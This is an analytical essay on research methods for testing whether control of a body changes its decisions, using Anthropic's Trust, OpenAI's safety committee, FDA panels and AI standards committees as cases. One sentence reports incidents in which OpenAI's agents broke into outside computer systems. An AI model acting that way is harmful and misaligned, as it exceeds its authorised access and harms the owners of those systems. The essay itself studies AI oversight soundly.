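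When bodies change hands at different times, using one that changed earlier as the comparison for one that changed later can bias the estimate. Suppose control lowers the approval rate by 6 points in the first year and 12 in the second, and body A changes hands a year before body B. In the year B changes, B's rate falls by 6 points because of its new controllers, and A's falls by another 6 because the effect there is still growing. A researcher who compares B with A would estimate an effect of zero. Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* that the standard regression makes such comparisons automatically. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each body only with bodies that have not yet changed hands.

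### Members chosen for a reason

A body's membership rarely changes at random, and sometimes an earlier decision causes the change. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and that he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The new board kept Altman, but a before-and-after study couldn't attribute that to the new membership, because the directors changed as part of the dispute that brought him back.

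Bodies also get new members because they are in trouble. Suppose a company usually has about two safety incidents a quarter, has eight in one quarter by bad luck, and appoints a strict new director in response. The next quarter it has two again. If incidents at rival companies stayed level, a difference-in-differences estimate would attribute the whole drop of six to the director, though the number would have fallen anyway. Orley Ashenfelter described the same problem in job training in 1978. Trainees' earnings tended to dip just before they enrolled, so some of the later recovery was not due to the training. An event study can show this problem as a sudden change in the last period before the new member joins, if the researcher has data from enough earlier periods to see what was normal.

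Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach made this problem central to research on company boards. *The Determinants of Board Composition* (1988) found that companies tended to add outside directors after performing badly. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) offered a model of why. A chief executive who does well is hard to replace and can bargain for friendlier directors, so boards become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays. Independent boards are therefore more common at struggling companies, and a simple comparison makes independence look useless or even harmful.

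*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, a 2003 survey, reported that the share of outside directors had little relation to a company's later performance but was associated with certain decisions. Weisbach had found, for example, that after poor results, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs if outsiders dominated the board. Outsiders may be tougher, or companies more willing to dismiss a chief executive may have appointed more outsiders.

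Anthropic's arrangements leave room for the same bargaining. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside counsel who helped design the Trust, reports that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive when choosing new trustees. If the company is doing well, management's opinion of a candidate probably carries more weight. The directors whom the trustees then pick may decide much as the previous board would have. A study would then find that the Trust had no effect, even though the result showed only that the first directors it chose were agreeable to management.

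One way around the problem is to study companies that were forced to change their boards. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) does this with US companies that new rules required to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they could not. Frontier AI is hard for outsiders to learn about, so a legal requirement for independent majorities might do less good at AI companies than at retailers, for example. But the study measured companies' performance, and directors who reduce profits can still improve safety.

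### When a director dies suddenly

Directors' sudden deaths seldom have anything to do with their company's prospects, so researchers have used them as a substitute for random assignment. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, examined such deaths at US companies between 1994 and 2007. Share prices fell by 0.85 per cent on average when an independent director died suddenly. The fall depended on how independent the director was and on the make-up of the rest of the board.

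Part of that loss might reflect the person's skill and contacts, not their independence. Nguyen and Nielsen addressed this by studying directors who sat on several boards and counted as independent on only some of them. Comparing the effects of one such director's death across those companies holds the person's abilities constant.

The estimate is credible, but it measures what investors expected a director to be worth to shareholders and uses no data on board decisions. It may also understate a director's value, because investors assume that the company will soon find a replacement. One death also usually doesn't change who holds the majority. Deaths that do would be far more useful for studying control, but they are rare.

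The death of a national leader is closer to a change of control than the death of a director, since a leader may hold power that no single director has. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They tested whether economic growth shifted more around these deaths than it normally does from one period to the next. It did, and the shifts were concentrated in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. They didn't test for an average rise or fall, because the effects of losing good and bad leaders would cancel out. A study of AI boards should probably use the same test, since a new majority might make one company more cautious and another less so.

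### Seats that change on a schedule

The General Assembly elects ten of the United Nations Security Council's fifteen members to two-year terms. A departing member can't be re-elected immediately, so these countries leave on a date fixed in advance, regardless of how they voted. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker compared the aid each country received on and off the council. US aid rose by 59 per cent when a country joined, and UN aid by 8 per cent.

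The timing of the changes in aid makes this a strong event study. Aid rose around a country's election to a seat and fell when its term ended, a pattern that a slow improvement in its relations with Washington would not produce. The increase was also larger in years with important diplomatic events, when a vote was worth more. The rise at entry is weaker evidence than the fall at exit, because countries campaign for seats and a rising regional power may attract both votes and aid. This is less of a problem in regions that mostly take turns.

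Loans follow a similar pattern. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), looked at up to 314 International Monetary Fund loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, and found that Security Council members had about 30 per cent fewer conditions on their loans. The three had earlier found that temporary members were also more likely to get a loan programme.

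These figures measure what outsiders will pay for one of the council's fifteen votes, not how its decisions changed. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto to pass. Researchers studying AI bodies could look for signs of pressure on a new director or committee member, which might include consulting work, investment in their company or a job offer. These are sometimes public when votes aren't.

Anthropic's board may one day turn over on a regular schedule. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Departure dates would then be known years ahead, though a director could still resign early.

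### Three dates for Anthropic's Trust

A before-and-after study needs a date for the change in control. For Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, there are three plausible dates: when it gained the right to elect directors, when it first used that right, and when its appointees became a majority of the board.

The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board in stages. According to Anthropic's announcement, its 2021 investment documents provided for a committee that would elect a first director in 2023, and the company replaced that plan with the Trust's special share when it closed a fundraising round in May 2023. The share initially let the Trust elect one of five directors. TIME, which reviewed the incorporation documents in May 2024, reported that this would rise to two that July and three in November, because the company had already passed the fundraising milestones.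 The Trust's right to a majority therefore dates from November 2024, well within the four years Anthropic had allowed. Accounts still get this wrong; in October 2026, for example, Kahn described the majority as something the Trust would have "eventually".

The Trust first used its right about a year after getting it, when the trustees appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent. Plushcap (2024) dates Anthropic's announcement of the appointment to 29 May 2024. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed on 28 May 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025).

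Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined the board on 13 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) did not say who had chosen him, but loops infers by elimination that the Trust did. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. It named all seven directors but did not say which four the Trust had appointed.

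| Date | Seats the Trust could fill | Sitting directors it had appointed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 of 5 | none |
| 29 May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | a majority | 3 of 6, if Liddell counts |
| 14 April 2026 | a majority | 4 of 7 |
| End of May 2026 | a majority | 3 of 6 |

The Trust could have had a board majority about 17 months before it did. Kreps resigned in May, and Palazzolo's chart of Anthropic's leadership, last updated on 18 May, still listed him as a director, so the majority lasted between five and seven weeks. At ten model releases a year, the board would have overseen about one release in that time. Kreps's seat was still empty in October.

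The date to test depends on how the Trust is supposed to work. If directors behave differently because the trustees could replace them, the effect should start in November 2024. If the effect depends on who votes, it should start in April 2026 and perhaps stop in May. A researcher who tests all three dates and reports only the strongest result has about a 14 per cent risk of a false positive, and testing several outcomes creates the same problem.

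Changes in control need to be dated for the board's committees as well as for the board itself. According to The Standard, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October. If loops is right about Liddell, the Trust's appointees held every seat on that committee but only half of the occupied seats on the board.

Other things changed in the same months. Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June, within two weeks of Kreps's departure, and the company's shares began trading in November. Kahn reports that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July, and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic brought about Cuéllar's departure by hiring him while he was one of the trustees overseeing it, so a researcher can't treat his departure like the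 end of a term, though nothing suggests that the job was a reward.

Differences between individual models also make the comparison harder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the prospectus cites the restricted release of Mythos Preview as an example of holding back for safety. So few decisions fall near each control change that a study's result could depend on whether this release came just before or just after the cutoff. But the company restricted Mythos Preview because the model was unusually powerful for cybersecurity, which it would have been under any board.

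### A new member on OpenAI's safety committee

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust and had left before the Trust announced its first director. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

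Christiano's views were already known. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. The people who appointed him presumably knew roughly how he would vote.

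His arrival has a known date, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it changed the committee's majority, because OpenAI doesn't publish the votes. It would have changed control only if the committee had been evenly divided or one vote short of a majority. Even if it didn't, he may persuade colleagues or ask questions that staff have to prepare for, as new members of city councils and appeals courts seem to do.

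His appointment is also a clear case of a body gaining a member while it was in trouble. Raj notes that it followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. If the committee delayed two releases in the six months after September and none in the six months before, the incidents could explain the change without him, as could the worry that led OpenAI's leaders to invite him. Comparing OpenAI with Google over the same months removes the effect of whatever affected both companies, but not the effect of the incidents, which involved only OpenAI's agents.

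### One switch and few comparisons

Suppose a board meets quarterly and one group gains control at one of twelve meetings. A researcher can use randomisation inference, calculating the before-and-after gap in the board's decisions for the real date and for each of the other eleven. If the real date gives the largest gap, the p-value is 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, and it can't be lower however large the effect. Reaching the usual 5 per cent threshold with a single switch would take at least twenty possible dates.

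Adding a second body lowers the smallest possible p-value far more than adding dates does. If control of one body could have changed at any of twelve meetings, the smallest p-value is 8.3 per cent. With two such bodies, there are 144 possible combinations of dates, and the smallest p-value falls to 0.7 per cent. These figures assume that every date was equally likely and, for two bodies, that the changes were unrelated. Anthropic's trustees took their time over each appointment for their own reasons, so even 8.3 per cent would overstate the strength of the evidence in a study of the Trust.

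Ordinary standard errors can make a before-and-after comparison look more certain than it is. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) made up state laws, gave them random dates and estimated their effects on women's wages. The usual method found a significant effect for up to 45 per cent of the made-up laws because it treated each year as independent evidence, even though wages in a state resemble those of the year before. A company's safety decisions probably resemble one another at least as closely.

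AI companies watch each other, so a change of control at one company can affect the companies it is compared with. A new law or a widely reported incident doesn't bias the comparison if it affects every company equally, but these reactions do. Suppose control by a safety-minded group adds 14 days of testing before a release. If rivals feel pressure to match it and add 7 days themselves, difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 7 days. If they instead release their own models a week earlier to win customers, the estimate is 21 days. Christiano wrote that he hopes all frontier companies will strengthen oversight and work towards shared standards. The more he succeeds in bringing this about, the smaller his measured effect at OpenAI will be.

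#### When a synthetic control helps

If no single comparison body resembles the one that changed, a researcher can build a better match from several. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unchanged bodies, with weights chosen so that it follows the changed body as closely as possible before the change:

choose weights w₁ … wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, to minimise Σ (changed body's outcome − Σ wⱼ × body j's outcome)²

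The outer sum runs over the periods before the change. If the company that underwent the change had average delays of 20 and 30 days in two earlier years, while one rival had delays of 10 and 20 days and another had 30 and 40, then giving each rival a weight of one half matches the company exactly. The effect is the gap in later years between the company's delays and the weighted average of its rivals' delays.

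The best-known example comes from Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2010), who studied California's 1988 tobacco-control programme. They built a "synthetic California" from a weighted average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut, which closely matched California's cigarette sales before the programme. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic version. The researchers then repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states as if it had adopted the programme. Of the 39 states, California had the largest gap after the programme relative to its gap before, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 2.6 per cent.

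Good comparisons are much scarcer among AI companies. With the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, the smallest possible p-value is again 1/12. Anthropic also scored highest of the twelve, so a synthetic Anthropic, as a weighted average of the others, would have a weaker framework than the real one even before the Trust did anything. Adding more companies wouldn't close this gap unless some of them scored higher. The method also doesn't account for rivals reacting to Anthropic, because the average is made up of those rivals.

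This method suits a body with a long record and many similar bodies to compare it with. CEN and CENELEC have several hundred technical committees, most of which have nothing to do with AI and no reason to react to what happens on JTC 21. If one company's employees took over the drafting on a single committee, a researcher could match that committee to a mix of others on the share of binding clauses in its standards over the previous ten or fifteen years. The match would need that many years because a committee may publish only a few standards a year, so a mix that fits just three years exactly is probably fitting noise.

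## Measuring influence from votes and texts

If one group has dominated a body from the start, there is no earlier period to compare against, so a researcher has to look at what happened inside the body. Recorded votes show which members supported each proposal, and successive drafts show whose wording was kept.

### Removing the interested votes

Suppose a panel approves a product by 7 votes to 5, and four of the seven members in favour have worked for its maker. Without those four, the panel rejects the product by 5 votes to 3. The calculation needs only the votes and a list of interests:

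new margin = (all yes votes − all no votes) − (interested yes votes − interested no votes)

Here the new margin is 2 − 4 = −2. A recount can reverse a result only if the interested members favoured the winning side by more than the original margin.

Most research of this kind concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult questions about new drugs. Members declare their financial ties, and the FDA publishes transcripts of the meetings. The committees only advise, but *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) reports that the FDA follows their recommendations in full 84 per cent of the time.

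Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, found 76 meetings between 2001 and 2004 with a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. They recounted the votes without anyone who had a declared tie to the drug's maker or a competitor. The margin moved against the drug at 31 meetings, towards it at 8 and not at all at 4, and the outcome never changed. But only 23 meetings had both a divided vote and a voter with a tie, so the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 12 per cent.

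Financial ties may well have decided a 2005 vote, just after the study period, on whether three painkillers should stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the drugs. The drugs were already controversial, so this meeting is a poor guide to how often ties decide a vote.

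A recount also leaves the interested members' seats empty, although other people would normally have filled them. In the 7–5 example, three of the other eight members voted yes. If four replacements had each had a three-in-eight chance of voting yes, the panel would have reached seven yes votes only 2 per cent of the time. Lurie and colleagues ran a simulation on the same principle. Voters with ties to a competitor cast 36 votes for the drug under review. If they had voted like their colleagues without ties, they would have cast about 29.5, and the number would rarely have exceeded 34.5 by chance.

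That result is odd, because a consultant to a rival company has a reason to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may show that a member already thinks well of the industry. If so, the money didn't cause the votes. They found no such pattern for ties to the drug's own maker, but they had only 11 meetings to examine.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter 2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to its maker as for members without ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board only for that maker. If members without ties voted yes 60 per cent of the time, these ratios would correspond to 69 and 88 per cent. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors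 voted much like members without ties. Part of both increases may come from companies choosing advisers who already like their drugs.

The estimated effect of financial ties on committee votes depends on which members are counted as having a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval when it uses the FDA's narrow measure of ties, and a negative link when it uses a broader one. Members' expertise explained their votes better than either measure did. Companies tend to hire knowledgeable people, so *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) estimates each member's skill and bias together. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers,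 some of whom are active in groups that drug companies fund. If a recount of the votes excludes members with known ties but keeps these representatives, it treats them as neutral.

### What a recount misses

Interested members can change other people's votes. Suppose one of the four, a respected cardiologist, had persuaded two of the three other members who voted yes. Without the four, the vote would then have been 1–7 rather than the recount's 3–5, so the recount would understate their influence. The recount can also overstate their influence, if some of the four would have voted yes without working for the maker.

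People without a vote can also persuade those who have one. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a company had flown a member of the public to a meeting to speak. These speakers had no votes, so removing votes and recounting would not measure any influence they had.

Interested members may also have changed the proposal before the vote. Suppose one of them persuades the chair to ask whether a drug is safe for patients who have tried everything else, instead of whether it is safe. The panel then votes yes, 10–2. Removing the four interested members, who all voted yes, leaves 6–2, which suggests that they made no difference, even though one of them had changed the question. On an AI company's board, the equivalent might be changing "Should we release this model?" to "Should we release it to selected customers?"

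### Estimating each member's leaning

Political scientists use whole voting records to estimate where each member stands. In a simple version, the chance that member i votes yes on matter j is

Pr(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(bⱼxᵢ − aⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the member's leaning, aⱼ is how hard the matter is to support, and bⱼ is how strongly it divides members by leaning. Suppose a lenient member has a leaning of 1 and a strict member −1. On a divisive matter with b = 2 and a = 0, the lenient member votes yes 88 per cent of the time and the strict one 12 per cent. If b is 0.2 instead, the figures are 55 and 45 per cent. A computer searches for the leanings and matter scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

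A researcher can use these leanings to check whether a group's members differ from the rest and whether the middle member belongs to the group. But unanimous votes show almost nothing about who leans which way, so the method needs a body whose members often split their votes. It also assumes that members vote independently of one another, given their leanings. If one director always copies another, the model will give both the same leaning, and influence will look like agreement.

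Canen and Iaryczower built a richer model from the transcripts and votes of FDA committees between 2007 and 2020. In their model, all members hear the same evidence and form a shared belief about whether a drug is safe and effective, apart from a fixed personal adjustment. Each then votes yes if the belief reaches a personal bar:

member i votes yes if θ ≥ vᵢ − κᵢ

The belief θ is the logarithm of the odds that the drug is good, vᵢ is how much the member minds approving a bad drug, and κᵢ is how optimistic the member was at the start. Canen and Iaryczower estimated how θ changed during a meeting by training an algorithm on members' explanations of their votes and applying it to the presenters' answers.

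Members of the same committee had similar bars in any given case, but the bars varied much more from one case to another. Canen and Iaryczower also simulated the same committee with different members, such as government scientists, which is the comparison a study of control needs. The new members did not consistently improve the recommendations. A similar simulation for an AI board would be only as accurate as the estimates of the replacement members' bars, and boards don't publish the votes needed to make those estimates.

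### When members follow one another

A researcher can allow for influence by adding a term to the simple equation:

Pr(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(bⱼxᵢ − aⱼ + g × mᵢⱼ))

The new quantity mᵢⱼ is the share of earlier voters who said yes minus the share who said no, and g measures how much members follow those earlier voters. With g = 1.5, a member who would vote yes 38 per cent of the time if nobody else had voted would do so 73 per cent of the time if every earlier voter had said yes.

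FDA committee members voted aloud, one after another, until 2007, and have since voted simultaneously and electronically. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often members follow earlier voters. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Votes were unanimous on 48 per cent of the questions under the old procedure and 29 per cent under the new one.

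In their model, each member forms a private assessment that is wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Some members also consider the votes they have already heard, which can be reasonable. Suppose a drug is as likely to be good as bad, two members have voted yes on their own assessments, and the third member's own assessment is no. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the drug is good by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and the third member's assessment divides them by 4, leaving odds of 4 to 1 that the drug is good. The third member therefore votes yes too.

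Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of members weigh earlier votes, but that only about 9 per cent of sequential votes would have gone the other way if members had ignored earlier votes, since these usually agree with what a member already thinks. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take account of earlier votes (55 against 38 per cent). The chair helped to draw up the seating plan, which determined the voting order. A group that named the chair could therefore seat its own members first and win over some of the rest, whose votes would be counted as independent in a recount.

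*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. It covers 563 FDA meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016, and finds that discussions covered more topics after the switch. Members who could no longer hear earlier votes had more reason to ask each other questions beforehand. Once the analysis accounts for the range of topics, the direct effect of the voting procedure falls by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero. This explanation also has a weakness, because a disputed drug probably leads to both a broader discussion and a split vote. I suspect that both explanations are partly right and that 9 per cent is an upper estimate.

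Later speakers do not always go along with earlier ones. On the FDA's panel for heart devices, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in sequence or simultaneously (*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*).

Members may also dislike dissenting. Suppose seven directors are considering a release, and their support for it, on a scale from −10 to 10, is 3, 2, 2, 1, −1, −1 and −2. If they vote on their own views, they approve the release by 4 votes to 3. Now suppose that each would rather join the majority than dissent, unless their support is above 2.5 or below −2.5. If the chair opens the meeting by predicting approval, the three opponents give way and the vote is 7–0. If the chair predicts refusal, three supporters give way and the board refuses by 6 votes to 1. The same views can therefore produce either result, and whoever shapes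 the directors' expectations can determine which.

### Separating influence from agreement

Two members may vote alike because they have similar views, because they heard the same evidence or because one followed the other. A researcher can't tell which from a list of votes. Isolating influence requires something that changes whether members can influence each other without changing their views or evidence.

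The FDA's switch to simultaneous voting can be used to measure influence only under certain assumptions. The questions before and after 2007 must have been equally hard, after adjusting for what the researcher can measure. The order of voting must have been unrelated to members' leanings. Newham and Midjord found no link between the order and members' education or status, which supports this assumption. Finally, members must have formed the same private assessments under both procedures. If simultaneous voting made the discussions broader, as *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests, this assumption fails.

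Estimates from randomly drawn panels require fewer assumptions, because chance decides who sits with whom. Without random assignment or a change of procedure, the estimate of g depends almost entirely on whether the researcher has described the members' leanings correctly.

### Tracing comments into the text

Many standards committees settle most matters by consensus, which leaves few votes to analyse, but researchers can trace influence through the committees' drafts.

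1. Collect every version of the text and every comment on it, with dates and the commenters' employers.
2. Match each comment to the clause it concerns.
3. Record what happened to the clause: the drafters adopted the commenter's wording, adopted the idea in other words, adopted part of it, or made no such change. The coders shouldn't know who sent the comment.
4. Compare acceptance rates by affiliation, separately for each kind of comment.

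The largest example of the first three steps is a study of US federal rulemaking, in which agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and then issue a final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies. It used language models to split the rules into single requirements and the comments into single claims. Other software picked out likely matches between requirements and claims, and a language model judged the uncertain ones.

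When an agency modified a requirement, it took wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the matched comments and adopted the substance of another 11.8 per cent in its own words. For newly added requirements, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. People who checked a sample without seeing the model's labels confirmed 80 per cent of the cases it had marked as direct borrowing, so the true rates of direct borrowing may be somewhat lower.

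These rates cover only requirements that an agency changed or added. Agencies left about half of the proposed requirements unchanged. Companies that like a draft will often want this, but the rates don't count cases where a company persuaded an agency to leave a requirement alone.

An agency's reply to a comment is a poor measure of whether the comment changed the text. Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court. This fits the larger study, in which agencies agreed at least partly with 36 per cent of the comments they answered.

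### Why acceptance rates can mislead

Different groups send different kinds of comment. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63 per cent of industry comments were mainly about economic costs, 67 per cent of law firms' comments were about legal authority, and 39 per cent of unions' comments were about safety. If drafters accept some kinds of comment more readily than others, the groups' overall acceptance rates will differ even if the drafters treat every group alike.

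In the table's invented example, the drafters of a standard accept 80 per cent of comments that correct its wording and 20 per cent of those that would change a requirement, whoever sends them.

| Sender | Wording comments accepted | Requirement comments accepted | All comments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 120 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 65 per cent |
| Civil society groups | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 per cent |

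The drafters appear to favour companies by 33 points, but the whole gap comes from the kinds of comment each group sent.

A gap that remains within each kind still wouldn't prove influence. The drafters may have already been planning the change, and an experienced commenter may have guessed this. A researcher with the working drafts can check whether the change was there before the comment arrived. Large companies can also pay people to write precise, well-argued comments, which drafters may accept on their merits. This is an advantage of wealth rather than deference to the company.

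Comments that ask for opposite changes to the same clause are more informative because drafters can't satisfy both. A researcher could have engineers grade the opposing comments without telling them who wrote each one, then check whether drafters side with companies more often than the grades would predict.

A standards body could hide the senders' names on a random half of the comments. With 600 comments from companies, 300 shown with names and 300 without, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in acceptance rates, provided that the drafters judged each comment separately. It would measure how much a company's name matters to the drafters, but not the advantage of having written the first draft.

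The advantage of drafting the text can even reverse a comparison of acceptance rates. A company whose employees wrote the draft has little reason to comment on it, and may use its few comments to ask for things the other drafters have already refused. Its acceptance rate could then be the lowest of any group, even though it wrote most of the text.

### Evidence from AI rules and standards

Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments about AI that US agencies received on 40 proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

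This counts against the idea that companies swamp regulators with technical material through public comments. But the study measures what commenters supplied, not what agencies used. A short comment from a company that builds the product may also influence an agency more than a long list of references. Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to public comments, and cite work by Yackee and colleagues finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

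*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a study of control. It compares two protocols, or sets of shared rules, that let AI agents built by different organisations work together. Google started one of them, A2A, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2025. The other, ERC-8004, came out of the Ethereum blockchain community's open standards process. Wang and Zhang used language models to label 4,323 public contributions by affiliation, type of argument, stance and whether the idea was adopted.

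Eight companies each hold one seat on A2A's steering committee. Maintainers accept routine changes without a vote. The committee votes on disputed changes, with a threshold of 51 per cent. If all eight companies vote, a change needs five votes, so any four companies can block it. Google has no more votes than Cisco or SAP, though two of the project's three most active contributors work for Google.

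Participation was almost equally lopsided under both arrangements. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone takes part equally and 1 means one person does everything, A2A scored 0.78 and ERC-8004 scored 0.80. An open process evidently didn't spread the work more evenly. But contribution counts measure how active people are, not how often they get their way. Wang and Zhang's follow-up, *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* (2026), separates participation from access to binding decisions.

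Their labels could support a direct test of influence that compares how often the project adopts proposals from the eight companies and from everyone else. The adoption labels would need improving first, because labels from four language models matched only moderately (kappa of 0.48), little better than those from the two coders who agreed on only half of the conditional approvals. Steering committee meetings and Google's internal reviews are also not on the public record.

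*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) examines delay rather than acceptance. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus, and between 1993 and 2003 it took longer and longer to agree on them. Simcoe compared these standards with documents that the Task Force published without making them standards, which companies had less reason to fight over. He linked much of the slowdown to conflicts between companies as the internet became a commercial business. Delay is a good sign that members disagree about something valuable, but it doesn't show whose position prevailed.

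Researchers studying JTC 21, the committee that drafts Europe's AI standards, have had to rely mostly on interviews. For *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) interviewed experts on the committee and civil society groups. Most of the experts identified serious barriers to civil society participation, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. Galvagna had few interviewees, partly because most of the experts' names are not public. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, also interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money.

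Team size matters because a group's effect on a text depends on how many comments it sends as well as how often the drafters accept them. A company that sends 300 comments and has 30 per cent accepted changes the text 90 times. A charity that sends 20 and has half accepted changes it 10 times. Comparing only acceptance rates would suggest that the charity had more influence.

Gornet's thesis also argues that standards can be weak because standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid difficult choices about values. A vague clause on fairness might therefore exist because nobody wanted to settle the matter, not because a company asked for it. A researcher would need to see the earlier drafts and the comments on them to tell which explanation is right.

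European standards committees normally collect comments in a standard form, with columns for the clause, the proposed change and the committee's response, so much of the matching and coding of comments is already done. If CEN and CENELEC released the completed forms for EN 18286, the AI quality-management standard, researchers could trace what happened to its 1,288 enquiry comments. Many of the forms would name a national standards body rather than a company, so the results would show which countries' proposals were accepted. Tracing a company's influence would also require the comments its experts made inside the national committees.

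### What votes and texts can each detect

| Kind of influence | Recorded votes | Drafts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Interested members tip a close vote | yes, with a recount | no |
| Members follow earlier voters | yes, if the order or procedure varies | no |
| One member persuades others in discussion | partly, with strong assumptions | only if someone wrote the suggestion down |
| A company gets a requirement softened | no | yes, if the earlier draft survives |
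| A company writes the first draft | no | only if the authors are known |
| A company keeps a matter off the agenda | no | no |

Votes are a good way to measure influence in bodies that decide yes or no on a fixed question and whose members often disagree. Company boards might decide such questions, but they keep their votes secret and their members probably agree most of the time. Texts are a good way to measure influence in standards committees, where most of the argument is about wording.

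The A2A project may have records of both votes and texts. Its steering committee votes on GitHub, where contributors also propose and discuss changes. A researcher could check whether companies that vote together on disputed changes also support each other's proposals when there is no vote. If they do, they may be a bloc, which would need five of the committee's eight seats to control its decisions.

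## Reconstructing a single decision

Statistical methods are of little use when a body has made only a handful of decisions. A researcher can still study one decision as a historian would, asking whether it would have been different if someone else had controlled the body. Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher writes down the rival explanations, lists the minutes, messages and dates they would expect to find if each were true, and then looks for them.

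### Turning evidence into odds

A piece of evidence counts for an explanation only if it is likelier under that explanation than under its rivals. Bayes' rule says by how much:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if control mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 1 that control changed a decision, then finds a memo that is four times as likely if it did as if it didn't. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The researcher then finds a letter that is half as likely if control changed the decision as if it didn't. The odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Finding the letter before the memo would give the same answer.

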